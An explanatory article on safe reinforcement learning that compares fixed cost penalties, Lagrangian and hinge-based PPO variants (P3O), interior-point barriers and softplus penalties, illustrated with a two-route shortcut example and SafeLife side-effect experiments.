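# Soft cost constraints in PPO for safe reinforcement learning, compared with Lagrangian and hard-constraint methods

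## What does it mean to limit an agent's behaviour softly?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some kind of unwanted behaviour within a limit. A delivery robot, for instance, should arrive quickly and seldom bump into anything.

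A soft constraint adds a term to the training objective that discourages the agent from exceeding a limit, but enough reward can outweigh that term. A hard-constraint method accepts only updates to the agent, or only actions, that are predicted to respect the limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, has no built-in limit on unwanted behaviour. Adding a soft constraint means changing the quantities that PPO already uses.

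### Reward, return and advantage

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the situation is. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written π, which gives each available action a probability in each state.

*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) describes the two usual ways to combine rewards into a return. For an episode of finite length, the return is the sum of the rewards. For an endless run, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. In both cases, training aims to maximise the expected return J_R(π), the average return over all the episodes that the policy π could produce.

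An average over whole episodes does not show which actions to change, so the algorithm uses the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. If the policy's average return from some state is 10, and turning left there leads to an average return of 12, the advantage of turning left is +2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm estimates advantages from a batch of sampled episodes, usually with a neural network that predicts returns, so the estimates are noisy.

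### What PPO clips

Collecting a batch of episodes takes a lot of work, so using it for only one small adjustment to the policy would be wasteful. But the batch describes the old policy, so it becomes a worse guide as repeated adjustments change the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO as a simple way to keep the new policy close to the old one.

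The algorithm tracks a probability ratio w for each sampled action: the probability that the new policy gives the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. A ratio of 1 means no change. PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the estimated advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε by the nearest end of it.

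If a good action has A = +2 and ε = 0.2, making it more likely raises its term from 2 to 2.4 at w = 1.2. Beyond that point the term stays at 2.4, so making the action even more likely gains nothing. For a bad action with A = −2, making it less likely raises the term from −2 to −1.6 at w = 0.8, and the term stays there as w falls further. If an update mistakenly makes the bad action more likely, say w = 1.5, the clipped term is −2.4 and the unclipped term is −3. The objective uses the lower value, which still changes with w, so later steps can correct the mistake.

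Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The negative average is largely due to one task, in which the trained policy ended up far worse than random.

Clipping in PPO caps how much the objective can gain from a change in the policy, but it doesn't limit the change itself. *The Clipping Function in PPO* (Liu, 2026) shows this by rewriting each term as min(w·A, A + ε|A|), where w is the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to that under the old one, and A is its advantage. For a single action with positive advantage, every ratio of 1 + ε or more gives the same value. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for one implementation,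 warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. That implementation therefore stops an update early once the two policies differ by more than a threshold.

PPO limits its step size softly. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), uses a harder limit, a fixed cap on how far the policy may move per update. The theory behind TRPO suggests penalising the distance moved instead. According to Schulman and colleagues, TRPO uses the cap because it is hard to find a single penalty weight that works across different problems, or even throughout one training run. Penalties on unwanted behaviour have the same problem.

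None of these mechanisms limits what the agent does in its environment. If the reward favours driving through a hazard, PPO will learn to do so in small policy updates.

### The cost function and its budget

To limit the behaviour itself, the designer needs a way to measure it. A cost function scores unwanted behaviour at each step, separately from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost functions. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazard or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

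The designer also chooses a cost budget d, the largest expected total cost per episode that is acceptable. With J_C(π) for the expected total cost under policy π, the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A decision problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ray and colleagues sum the costs of an episode without discounting, while *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the standard problem with discounted costs. This choice can greatly change what a budget means. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one hundredth of a collision at the start.

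Ray and colleagues justify setting a cost budget, rather than minimising cost, by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point, and below it the agent is free to pursue reward. They also conjecture that cost functions transfer between tasks better than reward functions do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

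They also acknowledge the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent that stays within its budget. On this view, the CMDP moves the problem of specifying what people want without solving it. They reply that cost functions, like rewards, can be learned from human data. That is a reason to combine CMDPs with learning from human data, but safety would still depend on the cost function, because J_C ≤ d restricts only the behaviour that the cost function records.

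The CMDP fits PPO well because expected total cost has the same form as expected return, so an algorithm that can estimate returns and advantages can estimate costs and cost advantages in the same way. Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count a limit on expected total cost among the most popular, partly because of this similarity.

### A limit on the average

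The budget limits the expected cost per episode, so a single episode can exceed it. For example, one policy might incur a cost of 25 in every episode, while another incurs 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 25 and satisfy a budget of 25. Whether they are equally acceptable depends on what a cost of 250 would mean outside the simulator.

Designers who care about bad episodes can use stricter constraints. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the limit. A constraint on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst tenth. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1.

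An expected-cost budget can enforce a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe steps. As Wachi and colleagues note, this probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 expected unsafe steps guarantees that at most 5 per cent of episodes contain any. But a low probability does not guarantee a low expected number. A robot that enters a hazard in 5 per cent of episodes and stays there for 100 steps has an expected count of 5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that a suitable cost function can make the expected-cost limit imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent.

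An agent under the stricter limits may need memory to perform well. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. An agent can go left, which earns reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. No episode may contain more than a set number of units of damage. The best policy goes left exactly that many times and then right, so it has to remember how much damage it has done. A policy that sees only its current position can respect the limit only by always going right, which earns the least. Under averaged limits, a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as one with a full memory.

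### Three places to put a constraint

Writing J_C ≤ d does not settle how an algorithm should respect it. In the literature the word "constraint" covers three different mechanisms.

One way to limit an agent's behaviour softly is to add a penalty to the training objective. The algorithm subtracts either a multiple of the cost or a function of the excess over the budget from the reward, then trains as usual. The penalty changes which behaviour scores best but doesn't forbid any behaviour, and a large enough reward can still outweigh it. The penalty applies only during training, so afterwards it affects the agent's behaviour only through the learned policy.

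Another is a condition on each policy update. The algorithm estimates how a proposed change to the policy would affect expected cost, and looks for an update that keeps the estimate within the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is the best-known method of this type. The method that Mestres and colleagues use is similar. Among the steps that satisfy a safety condition, it takes the one closest to the step that reward alone would favour. Both methods depend on estimates. Mestres and colleagues account for this by proving that, with high probability, the excess cost stays within a margin that grows with the bias of the estimates and shrinks as the number of sampled episodes rises. Their guarantee also requires assumptions that their own robot experiments do not fully meet.

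The remaining mechanism checks each action at run time. A separate component, often called a shield or safety filter, blocks or changes a proposed action if its predicted result is unsafe. Such filters can provide guarantees for the running system, as Mestres and colleagues observe, but they do not by themselves find the policy that earns the most reward within the limit.

The label "hard" can obscure the fact that these mechanisms restrict different things. A condition on updates limits a policy's expected cost, so individual episodes could still go over budget even if the estimates were perfect and every update complied. Guaranteeing that each episode stays within budget requires reformulating the limit or adding a check on actions, because enforcing an average more strictly does not provide that guarantee.

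### Why "soft" and "hard" cause confusion

Authors disagree about the boundary between soft and hard constraints, mainly over how to classify Lagrangian methods. These methods penalize cost and adjust the penalty's weight during training, raising it when the agent exceeds its cost budget and lowering it when it does not.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places Lagrangian methods at the soft end of a continuum, together with penalties added to the reward. The hard end consists of run-time filters that keep the system inside a safe set at every moment. The review recommends hard safety where one violation would be catastrophic, and soft safety for exploration in simulation or for violations from which the system can recover, such as briefly going too fast. Lagrangian methods are also soft in practice. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization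 for Continuous Control* (2019) reports that they often violate the constraint during training, because the weight on the constraint at a given moment may produce an unsafe policy.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) uses "soft constraint" in the opposite sense. It defines a soft constraint as one that a solution may violate, though violations lower the solution's score. Under this definition, CPO and the Safety Gym experiments, which included PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, count as work with hard constraints, because the CMDP requires J_C ≤ d even if the algorithm fails to satisfy it.

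The 2020 paper and the 2025 review disagree because the first applies the adjective to the problem and the second applies it to the method's behaviour. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a third meaning, using "hard" and "soft" to rank constraints by priority. In a drone experiment, avoiding walls and keeping the drones from coming too close together are hard constraints, and keeping them from drifting too far apart is a soft one, although all three are discounted sums of costs. The trained policy temporarily violated one of the hard constraints to get a drone through a tunnel. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an earlier survey with three classes: soft, probabilistic and hard.

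We can call a constraint soft if reward can outweigh the limit when the algorithm updates the policy. A penalty with a constant weight is soft by this test. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier is also soft at each update, even though it is designed to solve a CMDP and its penalty weight keeps rising while the agent is over budget. CPO places a hard constraint on policy updates, and shields place one on actions.

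### The shortcut example

A problem with a single decision is enough to compare the methods. An agent has to reach a destination and can choose between two routes. The long route earns a reward of 6 and has no cost. The shortcut earns 10 and has a cost of 1. The policy is one number, the probability p of taking the shortcut, which gives:

- expected reward: J_R = 6(1 − p) + 10p = 6 + 4p
- expected cost: J_C = p
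- cost budget: d = 0.25

Without a budget, the best choice is p = 1, with a reward of 10 and a cost four times the permitted amount. The budget limits p to between 0 and 0.25. Reward rises with p over that range, so the best permitted policy is p = 0.25, with an expected reward of 7.

Under this policy, three in four episodes have a cost of 0 and one in four has a cost of 1, so the policy meets the limit of 0.25 only on average. If the limit applied to every episode, only p = 0 would be allowed and the reward would drop to 6. Compliance is also hard to judge from a small sample. An agent at exactly p = 0.25 will appear to exceed the limit in a little under half of all 100-episode batches, by chance alone.

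The example also shows that clipping does little to keep the agent within its budget. At p = 0.25 the average reward is 7, so the shortcut has an advantage of +3 and the long route has an advantage of −1. Suppose PPO uses only the reward, estimates these advantages exactly and sets ε = 0.2. The shortcut's term in the clipped objective stops increasing at p = 0.30, but the long route's term keeps increasing until that route's probability has fallen from 0.75 to 0.60, which puts p at 0.40. A single update can therefore take the agent from the limit of its budget to 60 per cent above it while the clipped objective keeps improving.

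## What happens when the cost is subtracted from the reward?

The simplest soft constraint leaves PPO alone and changes the reward. The designer picks a constant weight λ and trains on

r − λc

instead of r, where c is the cost of the step. With λ = 2, a step with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1 counts as 3. This is a fixed penalty. Many papers call it reward shaping, a broader name for adding terms to the reward to steer what the agent learns.

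### One advantage in place of two

Returns are sums, so the penalty passes straight through them. As Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it out, the expected return of r − λc from any state equals the expected return of the reward minus λ times the expected total cost. An advantage is a difference between two expected returns, so it splits in the same way:

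A = A_r − λA_c

Here A_r is the reward advantage and A_c is the cost advantage. PPO uses this A in its clipped objective and needs no other change. Suppose turning left has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +0.5. With λ = 2, the combined advantage is +1, so PPO makes the turn more likely. With λ = 6, it is −1, so PPO makes the turn less likely.

Putting the cost inside the reward also means discounting both at the same rate, even if the designer set the budget for undiscounted costs.

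This objective does not include the budget d. Writing the penalty as λ(J_C − d) does not change which policy scores best, because λd is the same for every policy. One more collision lowers the score by the same amount whether the agent is at half its budget or ten times its budget.

### The shortcut example with a fixed weight

In the shortcut example, the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, which gives an expected reward of 6 + 4p and an expected cost of p. The penalised objective is therefore

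6 + 4p − λp = 6 + (4 − λ)p

The reward minus λ times the cost is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. For any λ below 4, the best choice is p = 1, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, four times the budget of 0.25. For any λ above 4, the best choice is p = 0, with a reward of 6 and no cost, although the budget would allow a reward of 7. At λ = 4 every policy scores 6, so no fixed λ makes p = 0.25 the only best choice.

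Training never settles at the budget because the sign of the shortcut's combined advantage, (4 − λ)(1 − p), depends only on λ. With λ = 3, PPO makes the shortcut more likely whether the agent takes it 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, so p keeps rising past 0.25. With λ = 4, the true advantages are all zero, so p drifts with the noise in the estimates.

Subtracting the cost turns the CMDP into an ordinary decision problem with one reward, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. A limit on average cost can make randomising necessary. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state CMDP whose only optimal policy randomises for most starting conditions.

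*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical case. An agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in the area between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place, but no fixed weighting of the three places can ensure that it learns to do so. If one region is worth the most, the best policy is to stay there permanently, and if all three places are worth the same, all policies are equally good.

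### When the trade-off is curved

The jump from p = 1 to p = 0 is abrupt because reward rises in a straight line with cost. Suppose instead that the agent can choose how closely to cut each corner, and that the first bit of risk saves the most time. Let the best achievable reward at an expected cost of C be 6 + 4√C, which still gives 6 at no cost and 10 at a cost of 1. The penalised objective now has a single peak, at C = 4/λ² for any λ of 2 or more. A weight of 4 gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.25, exactly the budget. A weight of 5 gives a cost of 0.16, and a weight of 3 gives 0.44. Setting the weight a quarter too low therefore results in 1.78 times the budgeted cost, compared with four times in the straight-line case.

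Many real tasks fall between these two cases. An agent that faces many small choices, each with its own ratio of reward to cost, will accept the ones whose ratio exceeds λ. The more such choices there are, the more smoothly the total cost changes with the weight λ.

In *Position*, a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain when a penalty can recover the constrained solution. If the problem is convex, so that the trade-off curve between task performance and cost has no dents, some penalty weight makes the constrained solution optimal for the penalised objective too. It is the only optimum if the task objective is strictly curved. But the right weight depends on the slope of the trade-off curve at the cost budget, which designers rarely know before training. They usually find the weight by trial and error, with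 a full training run for each guess. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding an acceptable penalty for training a neural network with half its parameters removed took seven runs.

Experiments with simulated robots show that behaviour can jump from one extreme to the other as the weight changes, and that a weight that works for one robot may fail for another. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost outside a safe area. When trained using TRPO with a weight of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Tessler and colleagues used PPO to train six robots under a limit of 25 per cent on average motor torque. A weight of 0.1 brought a hopping robot down to 15.7 per cent but left a humanoid at 28.5 per cent, above the limit. *Evolving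 Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) also found no single weight that worked well across its robot tasks.

### A penalty sweep in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced SafeLife, a grid game for studying side effects. Cells live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by creating patterns in marked cells or by removing unwanted ones, then heads for an exit. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, and the agent earns nothing for preserving them, so without a penalty it has no incentive to leave them intact.

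In *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, varied the side-effect penalty on three SafeLife tasks. The report does not name the training algorithm. It was probably PPO, since PPO is the default in the company's companion report, *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, and did better there than the alternative, DQN.

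The sweep ranked agents by a combined score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

Reward is the share of the available reward that the agent collected, length is the number of steps it took, and side effects are the share of existing patterns that it disrupted. An agent that does nothing scores about 0, and a near-perfect one scores about 100. The score also trades reward against side effects at a fixed rate, with one extra percentage point of side effects cancelling about 2.7 percentage points of reward.

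In the creation task, agents achieved fairly high reward or low side effects, but not both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative score, so doing nothing would have been better by this measure.

The removal task was easier, and scores were generally positive. When λ was small, its value made little difference to reward or side effects, as in the shortcut example, where every weight from 0 up to 4 leads to the same behaviour. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects then dropped to nearly zero because the agents had given up on the task. In between, both safety and performance suffered.

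The shortcut example does not predict that last result. If training found the best policy for each weight, a heavier penalty that lowered the reward would also lower the penalised cost. So either training did not find the best policy, or the penalty measured something different from the side effects in the score.

Both are plausible in SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each cell that differs from its starting state, apart from the agent's own cell and its goals, and adds λ back if the cell returns to that state. Their side-effect measure compares the final board with the board that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty and the measure differ most on boards with spawners, which keep producing new live cells at random.

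Wainwright and Eckersley's own results come from PPO and cover the creation and removal tasks with spawners. They raised the penalty gradually during training, and λ is its final value. The side effects here are those on the green patterns.

| λ | Creation: task completed | Creation: side effects | Removal: task completed | Removal: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
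| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Weights & Biases formula gives these creation agents scores between about −12 and −24 at all four weights. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 slightly reduced damage to green patterns but raised disruption of the randomly generated yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91. The penalty treated every newly spawned cell as damage, which gave agents an incentive to destroy what the spawners produced. Changing λ cannot fix this error in the cost function. The penalty worked better on boards without spawners, where a weight of 1 in the creation task cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 while task completion fell only from 0.48 to 0.42.

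In the third task of the Weights & Biases sweep, agents only had to find the exit. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the agents did not learn at any penalty weight to walk reliably through the robust yellow patterns instead of the fragile green ones.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents on randomly generated levels and ran the final tests on 100 fixed levels of each type, with ten attempts at each. The companion report from Weights & Biases describes the same arrangement, though the sweep itself does not state which levels its results come from. The test levels were unseen only in a limited sense, because similar generators produced the training and test levels. The results therefore show how penalised agents cope with new layouts of a familiar kind, but provide little evidence about how an agent would cope with new rules, or with many more fragile patterns than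 in training.

### The case for keeping cost separate

Ray and colleagues' first objection to folding safety into a single reward is that a designer cannot translate a safety requirement into the right weight and check the result before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The shortcut example supports this, since the critical weight of 4 comes entirely from the reward. If all the rewards were multiplied by ten, the critical weight would become 40, but the meaning of a budget of one collision in four episodes would not change.

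Their other objection is that a weight that produces a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. This is true, but it applies equally to Lagrangian methods, which have a budget but often exceed it during training.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a cost budget allows more accountability than a penalty weight λ. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.5 openly relaxes the requirement, while lowering λ can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. A language model that must never give unsafe answers could end up giving a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

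These arguments are a stronger case for measuring cost separately than against using a fixed penalty. A designer can still record c separately, train on r − λc, and compare the final cost with a stated budget, although an agent that exceeds the budget has to be retrained with a different λ. A separate signal also has other uses. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a second, "virtual" safety agent, intended to generalise across tasks, instead of subtracting the signal from the first agent's reward.

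### When a fixed weight is enough

Some researchers doubt that a separate cost is needed in principle. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions goals must meet for this to be true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Even when goals meet these conditions, a single reward may be awkward to write down, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives.

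Whether to subtract the cost or constrain it depends on whether the designer has a price for the cost or a limit on it. Suppose the rewards in the shortcut example are in pounds and a unit of cost is a £3 repair. Then λ = 3 is correct, and the agent should always take the shortcut (p = 1), which earns £7 after repairs, compared with £6 for the long route. A budget of 0.25 would be a mistake here because it would reduce the average to £6.25. But if the budget comes from a safety rule, no price can replace it.

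Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties work well for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. They also acknowledge the practical appeal of a fixed penalty, which works with standard training code and adds only one number to choose. A weight that adjusts during training can oscillate or diverge, whereas with a constant penalty weight λ, PPO optimizes the same objective throughout training.

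However, a weight that needs little tuning can still be a poor choice. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, uses fixed penalties as a baseline, with a simpler algorithm than PPO. The tutor is rewarded for keeping students engaged and penalised for two learning-related costs. In the larger experiments, changing the penalty weight from 0.05 to 5 made no noticeable difference. The paper still warns that a fixed penalty cannot guarantee that the cost limits will be met, because a large enough engagement reward can make harmful behaviour optimal. A range of weights can all give the same result because they are all too small, as with weights below 4 in the shortcut example.

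## How can the penalty be tied to the cost limit?

A fixed penalty penalizes every unit of cost equally, so training doesn't take the cost limit d into account. The designer can change this by making the penalty depend on how far the agent's expected cost is from d. The simplest version is a hinge penalty, which is zero when the expected cost is at or below d and grows in proportion to the excess above it.

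### The hinge in P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a hinge into PPO and called the result P3O. As in PPO, each batch of episodes provides advantage estimates, here a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for each sampled action. The batch also gives an estimate of J_C, the current policy's expected discounted cost. The algorithm then takes a series of small steps that reduce the loss

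L = L_R + κ · max(0, L_C)

where κ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The two parts are:

- L_R = average of −min( w·A_r, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_r )
- L_C = average of max( w·A_c, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_c ) + (1 − γ)(J_C − d)

L_R is PPO's clipped objective with a minus sign, because training minimises a loss. As before, w is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one.

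L_C predicts whether the new policy will exceed the budget. Its first term is the change in cost from the update, and its last term is the current excess over the budget. The factor 1 − γ puts the two on the same scale, because a policy's discounted total cost changes by the average cost advantage per step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.02 per step adds 2 to the total.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the current policy's cost is 27. Before the policy changes, the cost advantages average zero, so L_C starts at 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and the hinge penalty is active. The penalty reaches zero when the average cost advantage falls to −0.02, which corresponds to a fall of 2 in total cost. If the current policy's cost is 23, L_C starts at −0.02, and P3O behaves exactly like PPO until an update would raise the predicted cost by more than 2.

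The hinge applies to the batch average, so it is on or off for the whole batch. While it is on, it works much like a fixed penalty of weight κ, but it turns off once the predicted cost is back within the budget.

When there are several cost limits, P3O adds one hinge for each. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with separate limits on entering hazards and hitting pillars. Agents trained with both hinges stayed within both limits. Agents trained with only one hinge stayed within the corresponding limit but exceeded the other.

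### Why the cost clip takes a maximum

PPO takes the lower of two estimates of an update's benefit so that it doesn't credit the update with more benefit than the batch supports. For a cost, the higher estimate is the cautious one, so L_C takes the maximum. PPO's formula gives the same maximum if cost is treated as negative reward.

P3O therefore treats a costly action with A_c = +2 just as PPO treats a bad action with A = −2. With ε = 0.2, making the action less likely stops reducing the cost term once the probability ratio w falls below 0.8, but making it more likely keeps increasing the term as w grows.

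A minimum would reverse both effects. The penalty would keep falling as the policy made the high-cost action less likely, and it would stay constant once w passed 1.2, so it would provide no gradient for later steps to correct a mistaken increase.

### When the hinge gives the constrained solution

In the shortcut example, the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, and the hinge changes the objective to

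6 + 4p − κ · max(0, p − 0.25)

Up to p = 0.25, the score rises by 4 per unit of p. Beyond that, it changes by 4 − κ per unit, so any κ above 4 gives the constrained solution, p = 0.25. With κ = 5, for example, the score falls from 7 at p = 0.25 to 6.25 at p = 1. If κ is below 4, the score keeps rising and the agent should always take the shortcut (p = 1). With κ = 3, the score at p = 1 is 7.75.

No fixed penalty weight makes p = 0.25 the single best choice, but a range of hinge weights does, because the hinge bends the straight line at the budget. On the curved trade-off, where the best reward at cost C is 6 + 4√C, a fixed weight of 5 lowers the cost to 0.16, while a hinge with κ = 5 or κ = 50 keeps it at 0.25.

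The threshold of 4 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, written λ*. It measures how much extra reward a slightly larger budget would allow, per unit of added budget. Zhang and colleagues' first theorem generalises the example by showing that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest of the constraints' optimal multipliers. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty exact.

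The proof compares the penalty with the price λ*:

1. Take any policy that exceeds the budget by some amount x. The hinge charges it κx.
2. Since κ is larger than λ*, the policy scores less than it would if it paid only λ*x.
3. At the price λ*, with a refund for unused budget, no policy scores higher than the constrained optimum. This is the defining property of λ* in a well-behaved problem.
4. So every policy over the budget scores below the constrained optimum. Policies within the budget pay nothing, and the best of them is the constrained optimum itself.

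The second step of the theorem's proof fails when κ equals λ*. In the shortcut example, every p from 0.25 to 1 scores 7 at κ = 4, so most solutions to the penalised problem break the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a cleaner proof that requires κ to be strictly larger than λ*.

The proof also assumes that the problem is convex, which the third step depends on, and that at least one option lies strictly within the budget. When the policy is a neural network, the problem is not convex in the network's parameters, so for a trained agent the theorem describes an idealised version of each update.

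### Why a very large κ does harm

Any κ above λ* works in theory, but λ* is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues' second theorem explains why choosing an enormous κ to be sure of exceeding it is risky. The exact penalised problem averages over the states that the new policy would visit, but the batch contains the states that the old policy visited. A robot that starts turning left more often will reach corridors that the batch barely covers, so L_C will estimate their cost inaccurately. The hinge then multiplies that error by κ.

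The resulting error is at most of order κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies. If κ doubles, δ must fall to a quarter of its value to keep the same bound, so a larger κ requires smaller policy updates, which slow learning.

The full bound is

(1 + κm) · γ · A_max · √(2δ) / (1 − γ)

where A_max is the largest average advantage, for reward or cost, that the new policy has in any single state. Zhang and colleagues used κ = 20, γ = 0.99 and an early stop at δ = 0.01. With one constraint, these values give a bound of about 294 times A_max. That is far too loose to predict the error in a real run, but it does show how the error can grow with κ.

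The designer therefore has to choose a κ above an unknown value, but not too far above it. The right κ can also change during training, because λ* depends on the problem that the algorithm solves at each update. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. The first raises κ by a constant factor at every step, up to a cap. The second keeps κ fixed and rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the same κ suits tasks with very different rewards. They report stable results over a wide range of κ with the second method.

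The theorem does not cover a side effect of rescaling. If the algorithm rescales the cost advantages but not the term (1 − γ)(J_C − d), the two parts of L_C are no longer in the same units. The hinge then switches on too early or too late for a policy that starts within the cost limit.

### A barrier inside the budget

The hinge has no effect until the predicted cost crosses the limit. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), a method from 2020, applies pressure before that. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as PPO's clipped objective plus a logarithmic barrier:

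PPO objective + ln(d − J_C) / t

The logarithm falls slowly while J_C is well below the limit d and drops towards minus infinity as J_C approaches d. A larger t weakens the barrier, so it matters only very close to the limit.

For the shortcut example, the objective is 6 + 4p + ln(0.25 − p)/t. Its slope is 4 − 1/(t(0.25 − p)), which is zero at

p = 0.25 − 1/(4t)

With t = 20, the agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.2375 and earns 6.95, while the constrained optimum earns 7. This shortfall is the barrier's bias. It is always 1/t here, so it shrinks as t grows but never disappears.

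In return, the designer does not need to know λ*. The barrier gets steeper without limit as the agent nears the budget, so its slope eventually matches any reward. If all the rewards were ten times larger, λ* would be 40. A hinge with κ = 20 would then give p = 1, while the barrier with t = 20 would give p = 0.249.

A barrier can only start from a policy that is already within the budget. An untrained agent that picks either route with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.5. For this agent, d − J_C is −0.25, which has no real logarithm, so the objective is undefined and provides no gradient for training. The designer must first find a compliant policy by some other means, such as training on cost alone, whereas the hinge can start from any policy. Zhang and colleagues made the barrier's need for a compliant starting policy one of their main objections to IPO.

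Noise causes the same problem later in training. At p = 0.2375, roughly four in ten batches of 100 episodes will contain 25 or more shortcuts by chance. The estimated cost is then at or above the budget, so the logarithm is undefined even though the policy complies. A smaller t leaves more room below the budget. With t = 5, the agent settles at p = 0.20, where such batches are much rarer, but the expected reward drops to 6.8.

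### Rounding the corner: P2BPO and IP3O

Later methods are designed to allow violations, as the hinge does, but also to penalize the policy before it reaches the limit, as the barrier does. The penalties are easiest to compare as functions of x, the new policy's predicted cost minus the budget, which is negative when the policy complies. The hinge is κ·max(0, x), and IPO's barrier is −ln(−x)/t.

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, replaced the hinge's sharp corner with a smooth curve called softplus:

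softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

The curve is almost flat well inside the budget and rises like the hinge well outside it. Near the limit, even permitted costs receive some penalty, so Dey and colleagues call the barrier permeable. In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a treasure and may enter at most two hazardous squares. A path through two hazards is allowed but receives a small penalty, while a path through one or none receives practically no penalty. The aim is to stop the agent from swinging back and forth across the limit as a penalty switches on and off.

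The parameter β controls how much penalty softplus applies when the cost is below the limit. Dey and colleagues compared several values on a simulated humanoid. With β = 1, the cost oscillated and the reward was lower. With β = 100, which makes softplus nearly a hinge, the cost fluctuated sharply around the limit. They preferred β = 10.

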